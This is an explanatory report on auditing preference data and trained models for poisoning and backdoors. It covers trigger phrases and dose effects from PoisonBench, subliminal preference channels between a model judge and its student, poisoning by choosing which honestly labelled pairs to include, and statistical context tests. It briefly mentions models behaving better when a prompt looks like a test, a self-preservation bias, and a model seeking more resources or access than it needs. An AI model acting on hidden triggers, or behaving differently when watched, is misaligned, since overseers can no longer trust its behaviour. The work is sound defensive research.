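1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program subtracts one response's numbers from the other's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder learns 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
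2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes it in words. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results do not match its activity.
3. A regression estimates how each feature affects the chance of winning:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the strength of the feature in A relative to B, ℓ is the difference in length, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Including ℓ keeps a preference for long answers from being mistaken for a preference for whatever long answers tend to contain. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, as in these examples.

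| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| Anthropic comparisons | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | +11 points | 4% |

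The first two steps do not use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying for any. They show which preferences the labels could record. If no pair has one response that names a certain company and one that does not, the labels cannot directly record a preference about naming it.

The results can also guide repairs to the data. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the Chatbot Arena pairs in which voters had favoured harmful answers over refusals, a reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2 rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance. But the method cannot show whether a lobby planted the preference against sustainability or people disliked environmental advice they had not asked for.

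The descriptions are also incomplete: on average, the features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. They could miss a rare poisoned preference, because with only 32 features per dataset, a small topic may not get its own feature. The regression also averages over all prompts, so it can hide a rare reversal, as held-out accuracy can. To find a preference that depends on context, the developer would have to fit the regression separately for different kinds of prompt.

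### Preferences hidden in meaningless text

Both methods look for differences that people can put into words. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, showed that labels can also transmit a preference through differences with no apparent meaning. They used two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. One copy, the student, wrote five continuations for each of many number sequences. The other, the judge, was instructed to love a certain animal and labeled one continuation as preferred and one as rejected.

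The student then trained with DPO on up to 30,000 of these pairs. Magistrali and colleagues asked it 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favourite animal and measured the probability it gave to each option. They compared it with two control students, one trained on choices by a judge with a neutral instruction and the other on the animal-loving judge's pairs with every label reversed.

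| Judge's animal | Shift with the judge's labels | Shift with reversed labels | Difference | Questions where the judge's labels gave the stronger preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 52% |

The shifts are relative to the student with the neutral judge. For cats and lions, training on the judge's labels increased the student's preference for the animal, and training on the reversed labels decreased it. Since both students trained on the same number sequences, only the direction of the labels can explain the difference.

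The judge picked both a winner and a loser from five continuations. There are 20 ways to do this, equivalent to about 4.3 bits per pair. Magistrali and colleagues describe this as a channel of one bit per pair, which understates the judge's control and would be correct only for an annotator who receives two fixed responses.

The effect was also fragile. It almost disappeared for pandas, and after a second round of judging and DPO the differences for cats and lions fell to 8.2 and 9.6. The researchers had calculated the judge's preferences from its internal probabilities. When they instead had it choose between two continuations in the usual way, its labels did not transmit the preference. The student trained on the judge's labels then favoured the animal more strongly than the student trained on reversed labels on none of the questions about cats, 12% of those about lions and 34% of those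 about pandas. A judge already fine-tuned to favour the animal did better for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

The judge was a model that began as an exact copy of the student, so the experiment is not evidence that a human annotator could send such a signal. It matters more to developers who have models label their data, because a reader would see nothing suspicious in the texts or in any single label.

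### SALVE: turning a dataset into an instruction

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) introduced SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), a method for finding such signals. SALVE searches for the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) that makes the model fit the data best. It keeps the model's weights fixed, whereas training normally changes them to fit the data.

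The idea is easiest to justify when a model with a hidden system prompt s* wrote the responses. With another system prompt s, the same model has an expected loss of

L(s) = H + D(s*, s).

H is the unavoidable randomness in the responses, which does not depend on s. D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two prompts' response probabilities differ. D is never negative and equals zero when s = s*, so no other prompt can fit better than the original. This result assumes unlimited, unfiltered data. For preference pairs, Hu and colleagues prove a similar result only when each label has a suitable confidence level attached, which ordinary labels lack.

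Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE approximates the search in four steps:

1. A program puts a "soft prompt" in place of the system prompt. This is a set of vectors that need not correspond to words, 128 of them for number data and 256 for preference pairs. Training adjusts these vectors to lower the loss on the dataset.
2. The program asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it put the vectors into words. The model often gives a generic reply, such as that it is a helpful assistant, so one attempt is not reliable.
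3. The program therefore builds the text one sentence at a time. It keeps four partial prompts and samples 16 possible next sentences for each. It tries each of the 64 resulting texts as the system prompt, measures the loss on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four. It repeats this for up to 12 rounds on number data and eight on preference pairs.
4. It returns the text with the lowest loss from any round.

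Hu and colleagues first tested SALVE on number sequences from a model instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Each dataset had 10,000 samples, and they ran SALVE five times on each. The recovered prompt included the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One prompt included the phrase "with a profound love for cats" in its description of an assistant. When they used the recovered prompts as system prompts, the model named the right animal as its favourite 88% of the time on average.

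Seven methods that search for text without a soft prompt never named the animal. In one, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the data and proposed prompts over 50 rounds, but it produced only generic instructions, such as how to solve number puzzles. The description methods may fail in the same way, because they also depend on a model noticing something in the text. The sentence-by-sentence search contributed less than the soft prompt here. Taking the best of many complete texts also succeeded in 18 runs, and LARGO, an earlier method that uses soft prompts, succeeded in 17.

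SALVE also identified the animal in datasets that barely changed the models trained on them. The result could be a false alarm for those models, but changing the training method sometimes made the preference appear. When Hu and colleagues diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the point where training began to change the model's preference. SALVE did much worse when they had created the preference by altering the internal activity of the model that wrote the data, instead of its instructions. The final prompt named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, the search's candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but the search selected a different one.

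### SALVE on real preference pairs

For the test on preference data, Hu and colleagues filtered Tulu 2.5, a public collection of preference pairs, down to 740,000 candidates, with each response cut to its first 20 tokens. They selected the 25,000 pairs whose existing labels agreed most with an instruction to be sycophantic, and another 25,000 for an instruction to harm people. They did not change any labels, but DPO on the selected pairs still strengthened the intended trait more than DPO on 25,000 random pairs did, including in models unrelated to the one used for selection. Someone can therefore poison a dataset just by choosing which honestly labeled pairs to include.

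They ran SALVE three times on each subset with each of five models. They then gave each recovered prompt to Claude Sonnet 5, which listed five behaviours that training on the data might cause. A second call to the same model checked whether any of them matched the intended trait. The score is the share of ten such attempts that produced a match, and the table shows averages over the 15 runs.

| Data and method | Sycophancy | Harmful intent |
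|---|---|---|
| Selected pairs, SALVE | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Selected pairs, best of many complete texts | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Random pairs, SALVE | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The contrast with random pairs is clear on average, but five of the 15 runs on sycophancy data failed completely, scoring 0.1 or less. One of them produced an instruction to be mean, and another described a sarcastic assistant that sends cat pictures. Each of the five models had at least one run that scored 0.8 or higher, but a developer who did not already know the answer could not tell which run to trust.

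The scoring also makes sycophancy slightly too easy to find. On random pairs, one run returned an empty prompt, but the auditor still guessed sycophancy in four of ten attempts. An auditor may suggest sycophancy without evidence because it is such a common fault in language models. LARGO scored 0.70 for sycophancy in its best configuration, so SALVE's advantage over it was clear only for harmful intent.

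In these subsets, the researchers had chosen every pair for the same trait. Poison in only 0.5% of the pairs would be much harder to find. The 256 pairs used to compare candidate sentences would contain about one poisoned pair on average, and none 28% of the time, so even a sentence that correctly described the poison would hardly lower the loss. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that one prompt may capture only a dataset's most obvious effects, and suggest splitting the data and finding a prompt for each part. A developer could split it by topic or supplier, but the pairs containing a trigger might be spread across all the parts.

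Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that one fine-tuning attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, though it poisoned example answers rather than preference data. The developer therefore still needs to audit the trained model, even if the dataset passes every test.

### When the better answers carry the bias

Preference data can acquire a harmful bias even if every annotator is honest and nobody tampers with the labels or the selection of pairs. In RLHF, the model in training often writes the responses that people compare, and a label records which response won but not why. If the model's better answers also tend to be biased, annotators who reward quality will reward the bias too. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) call this problem "alignment tampering" in their paper of the same name.

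To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model that tended to use the word "AI" in its good answers but not in its poorer ones. This link was strongest when the prompt contained a common phrase. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When people labelled answers in the same way, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

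Both reinforcement learning and DPO then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. The bias did not grow when answers with and without the word were about equally good. But when answers with the word were only slightly better, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers still raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33%. Hahm and colleagues found similar growth for nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexism and self-preservation.

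A simple count would reveal this lean, since the answer with the word won 99.7% of the pairs in which only one answer contained it. Matched pairs can reveal the cause, which the count would not show. When the two answers were otherwise similar in content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word in 79.4% of pairs, but the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the one with the word higher in 76.9%. A developer who finds a lean can therefore show annotators pairs that differ only in the suspect feature. If the annotators do not favour the feature in those pairs, its advantage in the original data probably came from the rest of the answer.

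Removing suspicious labels would not help, because the labels correctly identify the better answers. Using an unbiased reward model did not solve the problem either. Four public reward models scored answers without the word higher in matched pairs, but when they were used to choose among the model's own answers, the word still became more frequent because the answers containing it were better. Two more robust types of reward model limited the bias to 59% and 67% of answers, but the answers also improved less. A better remedy may be to collect comparisons in which the good answers do not all share the bias.

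The preference data had a weaker effect on models without the built-in link. Reinforcement learning with the biased data raised the word's frequency from 10% to 21% in one such model and from 11% to 15% in another. This suggests that much of the rise to 100% depended on the first model's existing tendencies. When the researchers mixed the biased pairs into Anthropic's comparisons, the bias began to grow once those pairs made up only 5% of the total.

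Hahm and colleagues also tested a detector that samples many answers to the same prompt and checks whether they form two distinct groups, one with higher rewards. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary model. But when they used it to identify which prompts contained the phrase, its false positive rate was 56%. They built the link between quality and bias deliberately, and it is still unclear whether ordinary training creates similar links. Answer length may be a mild natural example, since longer answers often contain more useful information.

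## Comparing a model's behaviour across contexts

A model trained on a dataset that passed every check can still behave differently for certain users, dates or topics. Developers can test for this by giving the model pairs of prompts that differ in only one feature and comparing the responses. Such a context test can reveal a shift that doesn't show up in average scores, provided the developer thinks of the right feature to change.

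### Running a context test

A basic context test has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a behaviour and a way to score it. A program can count mentions of a brand, a reward model can grade helpfulness, and another language model can judge whether an answer is safe.
2. The developer writes each prompt in two versions that differ in one feature, such as a phrase, a date, a topic, or the user's identity or dialect.
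3. The model answers both versions under the same settings.
4. The developer compares the scores.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of this kind. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, 50 programming tasks in 121 contexts and sampled five answers for each combination, 30,250 in total. Another language model checked the code for security flaws. Without added context, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were, although the location had nothing to do with the tasks.

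It is hard to write prompts that differ in only one way. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that 17 reward models gave to texts in African American Language and in mainstream English. When software had converted the mainstream texts into the dialect, all 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher. On pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 tended to score the dialect versions higher. The software may have produced unnatural text, since speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of some of its output at only 3 out of 5. The human-written texts were also scored without a prompt, so the two results are not fully comparable. Still, a developer who had used only the converted texts would have been too confident about the direction of the bias.

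### Subtracting the reference model's shift

Clean models also adapt to context. For example, a model should tell a buyer in Germany about cars sold in Germany. Some ordinary adaptation is less obviously useful. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences among 15 countries shifted significantly with the task, such as writing a news article or a video script. A shift between contexts is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless a clean model does not show it.

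The developer can run the same prompts through a reference model and subtract its shift:

D = (S₁ − S₀) − (R₁ − R₀).

S and R are the rates at which the suspect and reference models show the behaviour, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark prompts with and without the feature. The formula is a difference of differences. Suppose the behaviour is recommending a certain car brand and the feature is a statement that the user lives in Germany.

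| Model | Without the statement | With the statement | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 5% | 25% | +20 points |
| Reference | 5% | 13% | +8 points |
| Difference of differences | | | +12 points |

With 400 independent prompts in each of the four cells, the standard error is

√((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 400) = 0.031.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 6 to 18 points. The extra shift is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still come from a difference between the two training sets that is unrelated to poisoning.

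Two models do not necessarily differ just because the shift is statistically significant in one and not in the other. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) therefore estimates the difference between the two shifts directly. In one comparison, a change of prompt raised an agreement score by 0.080 for a GPT model and 0.014 for a Claude model. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.172 to 0.045, so the two models may have responded equally.

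When the models start from different rates, the result also depends on whether the developer measures change as a ratio or in percentage points. If one model goes from 1% to 2% and the other from 10% to 20%, both rates double, but the first rises by 1 point and the second by 10. The developer should choose the measure before seeing the results.

### What to use as the reference

A model before fine-tuning is a poor substitute for a reference model trained on clean data. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers. Training only on correct answers lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, and by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B when Qwen answered without reasoning first. These estimates are rough because the test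 had only 35 requests, but a developer who compared a poisoned model with its version before fine-tuning could mistake a side effect of ordinary training for an effect of the poison.

Often no clean model exists, because the developer doesn't know which data to trust. A checkpoint saved before preference training is usually available. Comparing the trained model with it helps show that a shift appeared during that training, but not whether honest or poisoned labels caused the shift. The checkpoint may also contain poison from earlier fine-tuning examples, in which case subtracting its results would remove part of the effect the developer is looking for.

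Using a second model trained on another supplier's data as a reference avoids some of these problems. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to outsourced training. It compares models from two independent providers and treats inconsistencies as possible signs of a backdoor, without assuming that either model is clean. For preference data, the two suppliers' annotators may have different tastes, so some differences will be innocent. If both datasets contain the same poison, the difference of differences could be close to zero. Using several references makes this less likely, and the developer can use any disagreement among them to estimate how much ordinary models vary.

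The same judge should score both models, whatever the reference. Kaplan points out that a consistent bias in the judge then largely cancels out, unless the judge cannot detect any of the change.

### PoisonBench

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest context tests of poisoned preference data. They trained 22 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with DPO. The poisoned pairs favoured answers that mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration in one set of experiments, and answers that were worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, in the other. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

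For each poisoned model, Fu and colleagues trained a clean model in the same way and computed two measures. For mentions of a name, these are

triggered change = f(poisoned, trigger) − f(clean),
normality = 1 − |f(poisoned, no trigger) − f(clean)|,

where f is the share of answers that mention the name. For answer quality, they used a reward model's average score and reversed the sign of the first measure, so that a larger number means a larger drop.

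| | Mentioning a name | Worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Anthropic comparisons | UltraFeedback |
| Poisoned share of pairs | 3% | 5% |
| Triggered change, range of model averages | 0.7 to 81.9 points | 13.1 to 33.5 points |
| Change without the trigger, range of model averages | 0.1 to 7.2 points | 0.3 to 1.4 points |

Without the trigger, most models stayed within 2 points of their clean versions. The exceptions in the name experiments were Llama-2-13B, which differed by 7.2 points, and Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, which each differed by just over 2. Vulnerability rose with model size in the Qwen-2.5 family but fell with size in Yi-1.5, so larger models were not consistently safer.

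The formula for the triggered change has only one value for the clean model, so it does not subtract any change the trigger causes in that model, as a full difference of differences would. This hardly matters for mentions of Tesla, because the trigger "What do you think?" is unlikely to make a clean model mention Tesla. It could matter more for helpfulness, since the extra question might change a clean model's answer.

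A change of less than 2 percentage points can also be large for a rare behaviour. The clean Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla in 5 of 8,552 answers. Without the trigger, the poisoned version's rate differed by 0.47 points, or about 40 answers. The count could not have fallen by 40, so it must have risen to about 45, roughly nine times the clean model's count. The poisoned model's normality score was still 99.5%. A developer with a clean reference model and several thousand answers could have noticed the increase without knowing the trigger.

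### Triggers the model never saw in training

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues put a year in every prompt. The clean pairs used 2022 or 2023, and the poisoned pairs, 3% of the total, used 2024 or 2025. They also tested the models on other years.

| Year in the prompt | Use in training | Helpfulness, Llama-3-8B | Helpfulness, Qwen-1.5-14B | Truthfulness, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | 62.99 | 62.66 | 71.28 |
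| 2023 | Clean pairs | 63.18 | 63.12 | 71.08 |
| 2024 | Poisoned pairs | 27.46 | 18.82 | 62.47 |
| 2026 | None | 28.22 | 18.69 | 53.48 |
| 2027 | None | 32.08 | 18.65 | 52.47 |

The models had learned a boundary between earlier and later years instead of memorising the two poisoned years. This makes the developer's task easier, because testing with any later year would expose the change. Version numbers gave a similar result, although the effect on Llama-3-8B's helpfulness was smaller and weakened for later versions. The set-up favoured the attacker, because no honest pair mentioned 2024 or 2025.

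The effects of phrases carried over to paraphrases much less well. In Llama-3-8B, the exact question "What do you think?" lowered helpfulness by 48.0 points, while the paraphrase "What are your thoughts?" lowered it by 19.2 points and "How do you see it?" by only 2.4. A developer who tried only the second paraphrase might dismiss the result as noise, so it is worth testing several wordings of each suspicious phrase.

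### Dose, wording and training method

With the same target, Tesla, and the same share of poisoned data, Llama-3-8B's triggered change ranged from 5 to 97 points depending on the trigger.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that triggers tend to work best when they do not fit the surrounding text. This is probably partly because opposing labels in the honest data weaken a common trigger more than a rare one, and many honest prompts contain "please" while few contain "energy saving mode". An odd phrase should also be easier to find by reading the data, so an attacker may have to choose between a strong effect and a trigger that looks ordinary.

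To measure the effect of dose, they varied the poisoned share r from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the mention rate f. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, the line was

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41.

Each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplied the rate by e^1.43, or about 4.2. At 0.1% poison, the equation predicts a rise from 0.061% to 0.070%, which would take more than a million prompts per context to detect reliably. This suggests that very small doses have little effect, although Fu and colleagues take the relationship as evidence that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect. The fit breaks down at higher doses. For Trump in the same model, it predicts a rate of 189% at 3% poison, but the measured rate was about 86%.

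The training method mattered less. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four alternatives on Llama-2-7B, poisoning either helpfulness or harmlessness. The average triggered change was 30.0 points for DPO and 28.6 for rDPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate flipped labels. IPO, which limits how far training can widen the gap between two responses, had the smallest change, at 22.7. However, without the trigger, helpfulness still changed by 21 points under IPO and by 9 to 12 under the other methods, far more than the usual 2. The normality measure uses an absolute value, so it does not show whether the answers became better or worse.

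Finding the trigger makes the poisoned behaviour much easier to remove. When Fu and colleagues retrained the poisoned Llama-3-8B on prompts containing the trigger, paired with normal answers, the number of answers mentioning Trump fell from 7,397 of 8,552 to 18, fewer than the clean model's 36.

### Dialect as the changed feature

A trigger can also be a way of writing, such as a dialect. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired prompts in African American English with toxic, stereotyped answers and mixed them into ordinary training examples. They gave the models matched prompts in that dialect and in standard English, and used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of the answers. Because they poisoned instruction-tuning data, which consists of example answers, the study is not direct evidence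 about preference labels.

The table gives the toxicity gap between the dialects for two Llama models trained on about 4,000 examples. The extra gap is the gap with poison minus the gap without it.

| Poisoned share | Gap, 1 billion parameters | Extra gap | Gap, 3 billion parameters | Extra gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 | | 4.5 | |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | +0.7 | 0.1 | −4.4 |
| 1% | 6.2 | +5.9 | 2.2 | −2.3 |
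| 5% | 12.3 | +12.0 | 30.6 | +26.1 |

At 5% poisoning, both models became much more toxic in response to the dialect. The results with less poisoned data are harder to interpret because the gap shrank in the larger model. With about 15,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones, the gap was 58.7 in the smaller model and 0.6 in the larger one. These results show no consistent pattern, although Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models amplify the bias more. They also report no margins of error for the scores.

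Their results for Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, show why the second subtraction matters. With 1% poison, the toxicity of its responses rose by 9.8 points for African American English and 9.1 points for standard English, so only 0.7 points were specific to the dialect. Without the second subtraction, the 9.8-point rise would look like a strong dialect effect.

These results may not carry over to preference data, because the effect of poisoning depends on the training stage. In PoisonBench, moving the poison from the preference pairs to the fine-tuning examples raised Phi-2's average triggered change from 3.6 to 86.4 points. Sanderson and colleagues also found that clean preference training can undo a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning. It is therefore unclear whether poisoned preference labels would create a dialect bias as easily, or whether this bias would have survived further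 training.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a behaviour appears in 2% of ordinary answers and the developer wants to detect a rise to 10%. With a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, each context needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.08² ≈ 135 prompts.

Estimating a difference of differences takes more data, because the reference model's two rates are also uncertain. The table also covers the case where the developer tests 500 contexts and tightens the threshold to compensate.

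| Change to detect | One context | 500 contexts, prompts for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10%, one model | 135 | 385 |
| 2% to 10%, minus a reference that stays at 2% | 185 | 520 |
| 2% to 4%, one model | 1,140 | 3,250 |
| 0.4% to 0.9%, one model | 4,050 | 11,600 |

These figures assume independent prompts. Six paraphrases of one question provide less information than six different questions, and in Kaplan's data the similarity between paraphrases increased the variance of some comparisons by up to a factor of three. Kaplan therefore treated each question and its paraphrases as one unit. He also ran a null test, in which the same model answered every question twice. Any apparent difference between the two sets of answers must be noise, so the test shows whether the margins of error are realistic. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the automatic judge, so adding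 questions would improve the test more than using a better judge.

Matched prompts also allow a paired test, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparing two models. The same idea applies to two contexts. McNemar's test, which Mire and colleagues used for their accuracy comparison, ignores prompts that give the same result in both contexts. If b prompts show the behaviour only with the feature and c only without it, the test statistic is

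z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Suppose 200 prompts produce the behaviour 76 times with the feature and 60 times without it. An unpaired test gives z = 1.7, which is not significant. But if 50 of the prompts produce it both times, then 26 produce it only with the feature (b) and 10 only without it (c), and a paired test gives z = 2.7, which is significant. Pairing helps most when some prompts tend to produce the behaviour in any context. It makes little difference when the behaviour is almost absent without the trigger.

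### Testing hundreds of contexts

At a 5% threshold, a developer who tests 500 harmless contexts should expect about 25 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01% here. This raises the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to 3.89 and the number of prompts needed from 135 to about 385.

Two other corrections, both available in the library *evalci* (2026), can detect more real effects from the same data. Holm's method sorts the results from strongest to weakest and tests the first at 5%/500, the second at 5%/499 and so on, stopping at the first result that fails. It keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged contexts. That is often enough for a first screening, since the developer will investigate the flagged contexts anyway.

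Screening in two stages also saves prompts. The developer could test all 500 contexts with 135 prompts each at the ordinary threshold, then retest the 26 or so that stand out with about 265 new prompts each. This takes about 74,000 prompts with a changed feature instead of 192,500. However, a real rise to 10% must show up in both tests, so the chance of detecting it falls from 80% to about 64%.

CrowdStrike's result for Tibet shows how much multiple testing matters. Each context had only 250 answers, so a rise from 19% to 27.2% is about 2.2 standard errors if the answers were independent. Among 120 comparisons, chance would produce three or four differences that large. The broader pattern is more convincing than this figure, because CrowdStrike found significant shifts for several terms politically sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the banned religious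 movement Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied.

Even a confirmed shift in behaviour between contexts does not prove that anyone poisoned the data. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that the insecure code may be an unintended side effect of political training.

Large differences can be detected with far fewer prompts. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that raises an alarm only when the difference from a reference exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. The test compared Llama 3's translations with those of a much better translation model and detected the difference in nearly all cases after 100 samples. But the two models differed in general translation ability, whereas a subtle backdoor might change only a few answers, even in the context that triggers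 it.

### Testing the reward model

A developer who uses RLHF can run a context test before training the language model. The reward model scores the same two responses, A and B, to a prompt with and without the feature. Write g for the score gap r(x, A) − r(x, B). The difference of differences is then

D = (g₁ − g₀ in the suspect model) − (g₁ − g₀ in the reference model).

The developer should compare gaps instead of raw scores, since a feature could raise both scores by 5 without changing which response wins. Two reward models may also use different scales, so the developer can convert each gap into a win probability with σ(g) or count how often the feature reverses the winner. Reward scores involve no sampling, so one pass through the data is enough, and the developer can include responses that a language model would rarely write.

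*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test that adds a short statement of identity to the responses. The researchers trained reward models on public preference data, including legal advice from Reddit. In one test, a model based on Llama 2 scored two copies of the same answer, and the copy that began with "I am a woman" scored higher in 98.8% of cases. When the researchers added the sentence only to the worse of two answers, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from about 79%.

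Nobody had planted this preference. Kumar and colleagues traced it to the training data by testing the underlying language models before preference training. These models had varied preferences, but after training on the Reddit data they all favoured the same statement. Finding this in several different models made the comparison more convincing than a single checkpoint would have.

With DPO, the developer can instead compare the probabilities that the language model assigns to two fixed responses. Wu, Hong and colleagues showed experimentally that this comparison can reveal a learned preference that seldom appears in sampled answers.

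### What a negative result rules out

If a behaviour never appears in n independent answers, its true rate could still be above zero. The largest rate p at which the behaviour would be absent from all n answers at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n. After 135 answers without the behaviour, the developer can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 2.2%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without the behaviour. For 95% confidence across 500 contexts at once, with n answers in each, the limit for each context is about 9.2/n.

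For behaviours that also occur normally, the developer has to show that the interval around the difference excludes any change large enough to matter, not just that the difference is statistically insignificant. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) applied this test when checking whether a commercial model's treatment of different groups had changed over a year. None of the nine comparisons showed a significant change after Holm's correction, but the data could rule out a change of 0.2 standard deviations for only five of them, leaving the other four inconclusive.

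These limits apply only to the prompts and settings tested. Kaplan's most striking result comes from a setting that developers might not think of as a context. He compared a Qwen model trained on 75% harmful medical advice with one trained only on correct advice, using questions about whether the model would seek more resources or access than it needed.

| Harmful share of training answers | Change in acceptable answers, reasoning on | Change in acceptable answers, reasoning off |
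|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

With reasoning on, the test put the effect of the 75% dose within 3 points of zero. That conclusion was sound for that setting, but the same model was 30 points worse when it answered without reasoning. Kaplan used fine-tuning examples, so poisoned preference labels may have a different effect. Still, developers should test reasoning models in both settings, especially if customers can turn reasoning off.

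The test questions can also hide a shift. With reasoning on, the reference model gave an acceptable answer about 97% of the time, so small differences between models were hard to see. Questions that the reference model answers less well would make such differences easier to detect. A model might also behave better when a prompt looks like a test. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected his results, but could not rule it out.

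Testing more prompts cannot make up for leaving out the context that triggers the behaviour. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in none of the 500 contexts tested, all 500,000 answers may look normal. The developer can then put an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs in those contexts, but has learned little about others.

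## Searching for contexts nobody thought to test

The simplest way to reach contexts that nobody listed is to run the model on a random sample of ordinary prompts. If the relevant context occurs in 1 of every 10,000 prompts, a sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.9999^10,000), and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 prompts. Developers can run that many, so random testing should turn up such a context if the model's response to it is blatant.

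Random testing works much less well when the shift is too small to notice in one response. In the earlier example, where a behaviour rises from 2% to 10% of answers in one context, detecting the change takes about 135 prompts from that context. A random sample would have to contain 1.35 million prompts to include that many. The developer can't tell which prompts those 135 are, and so sees only the overall rate, which rises from 2% to 2.0008%. Detecting that rise by comparing two models would take nearly 5 billion answers from each. Random testing also misses a trigger that ordinary users never type. Developers can't try every possible phrase either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases.

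Developers therefore need evidence that narrows the search. Someone with the model's weights can search them for traces of a trigger, while an outside auditor may only be able to prompt the model and read its responses.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The idea is that training a model to react to a particular word should change the weights that process that word more than it usually would. The method has four steps:

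1. A program subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect, which leaves a matrix of differences, ΔW, for each part of the model it examines.
2. It runs every token in the vocabulary through the trusted base model and records the vector x that reaches each layer. The length of ΔW·x measures how much the layer's response to that token differs between the two models.
3. It makes the same measurement on pairs of clean fine-tuned models and calculates z = (‖ΔW·x‖ − μ) / s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean pairs.
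4. It takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters.

The third step matters because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. The raw measurements from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar tested the method on three triggers with and without the comparison to clean pairs. It recovered all three with the comparison and none without it.

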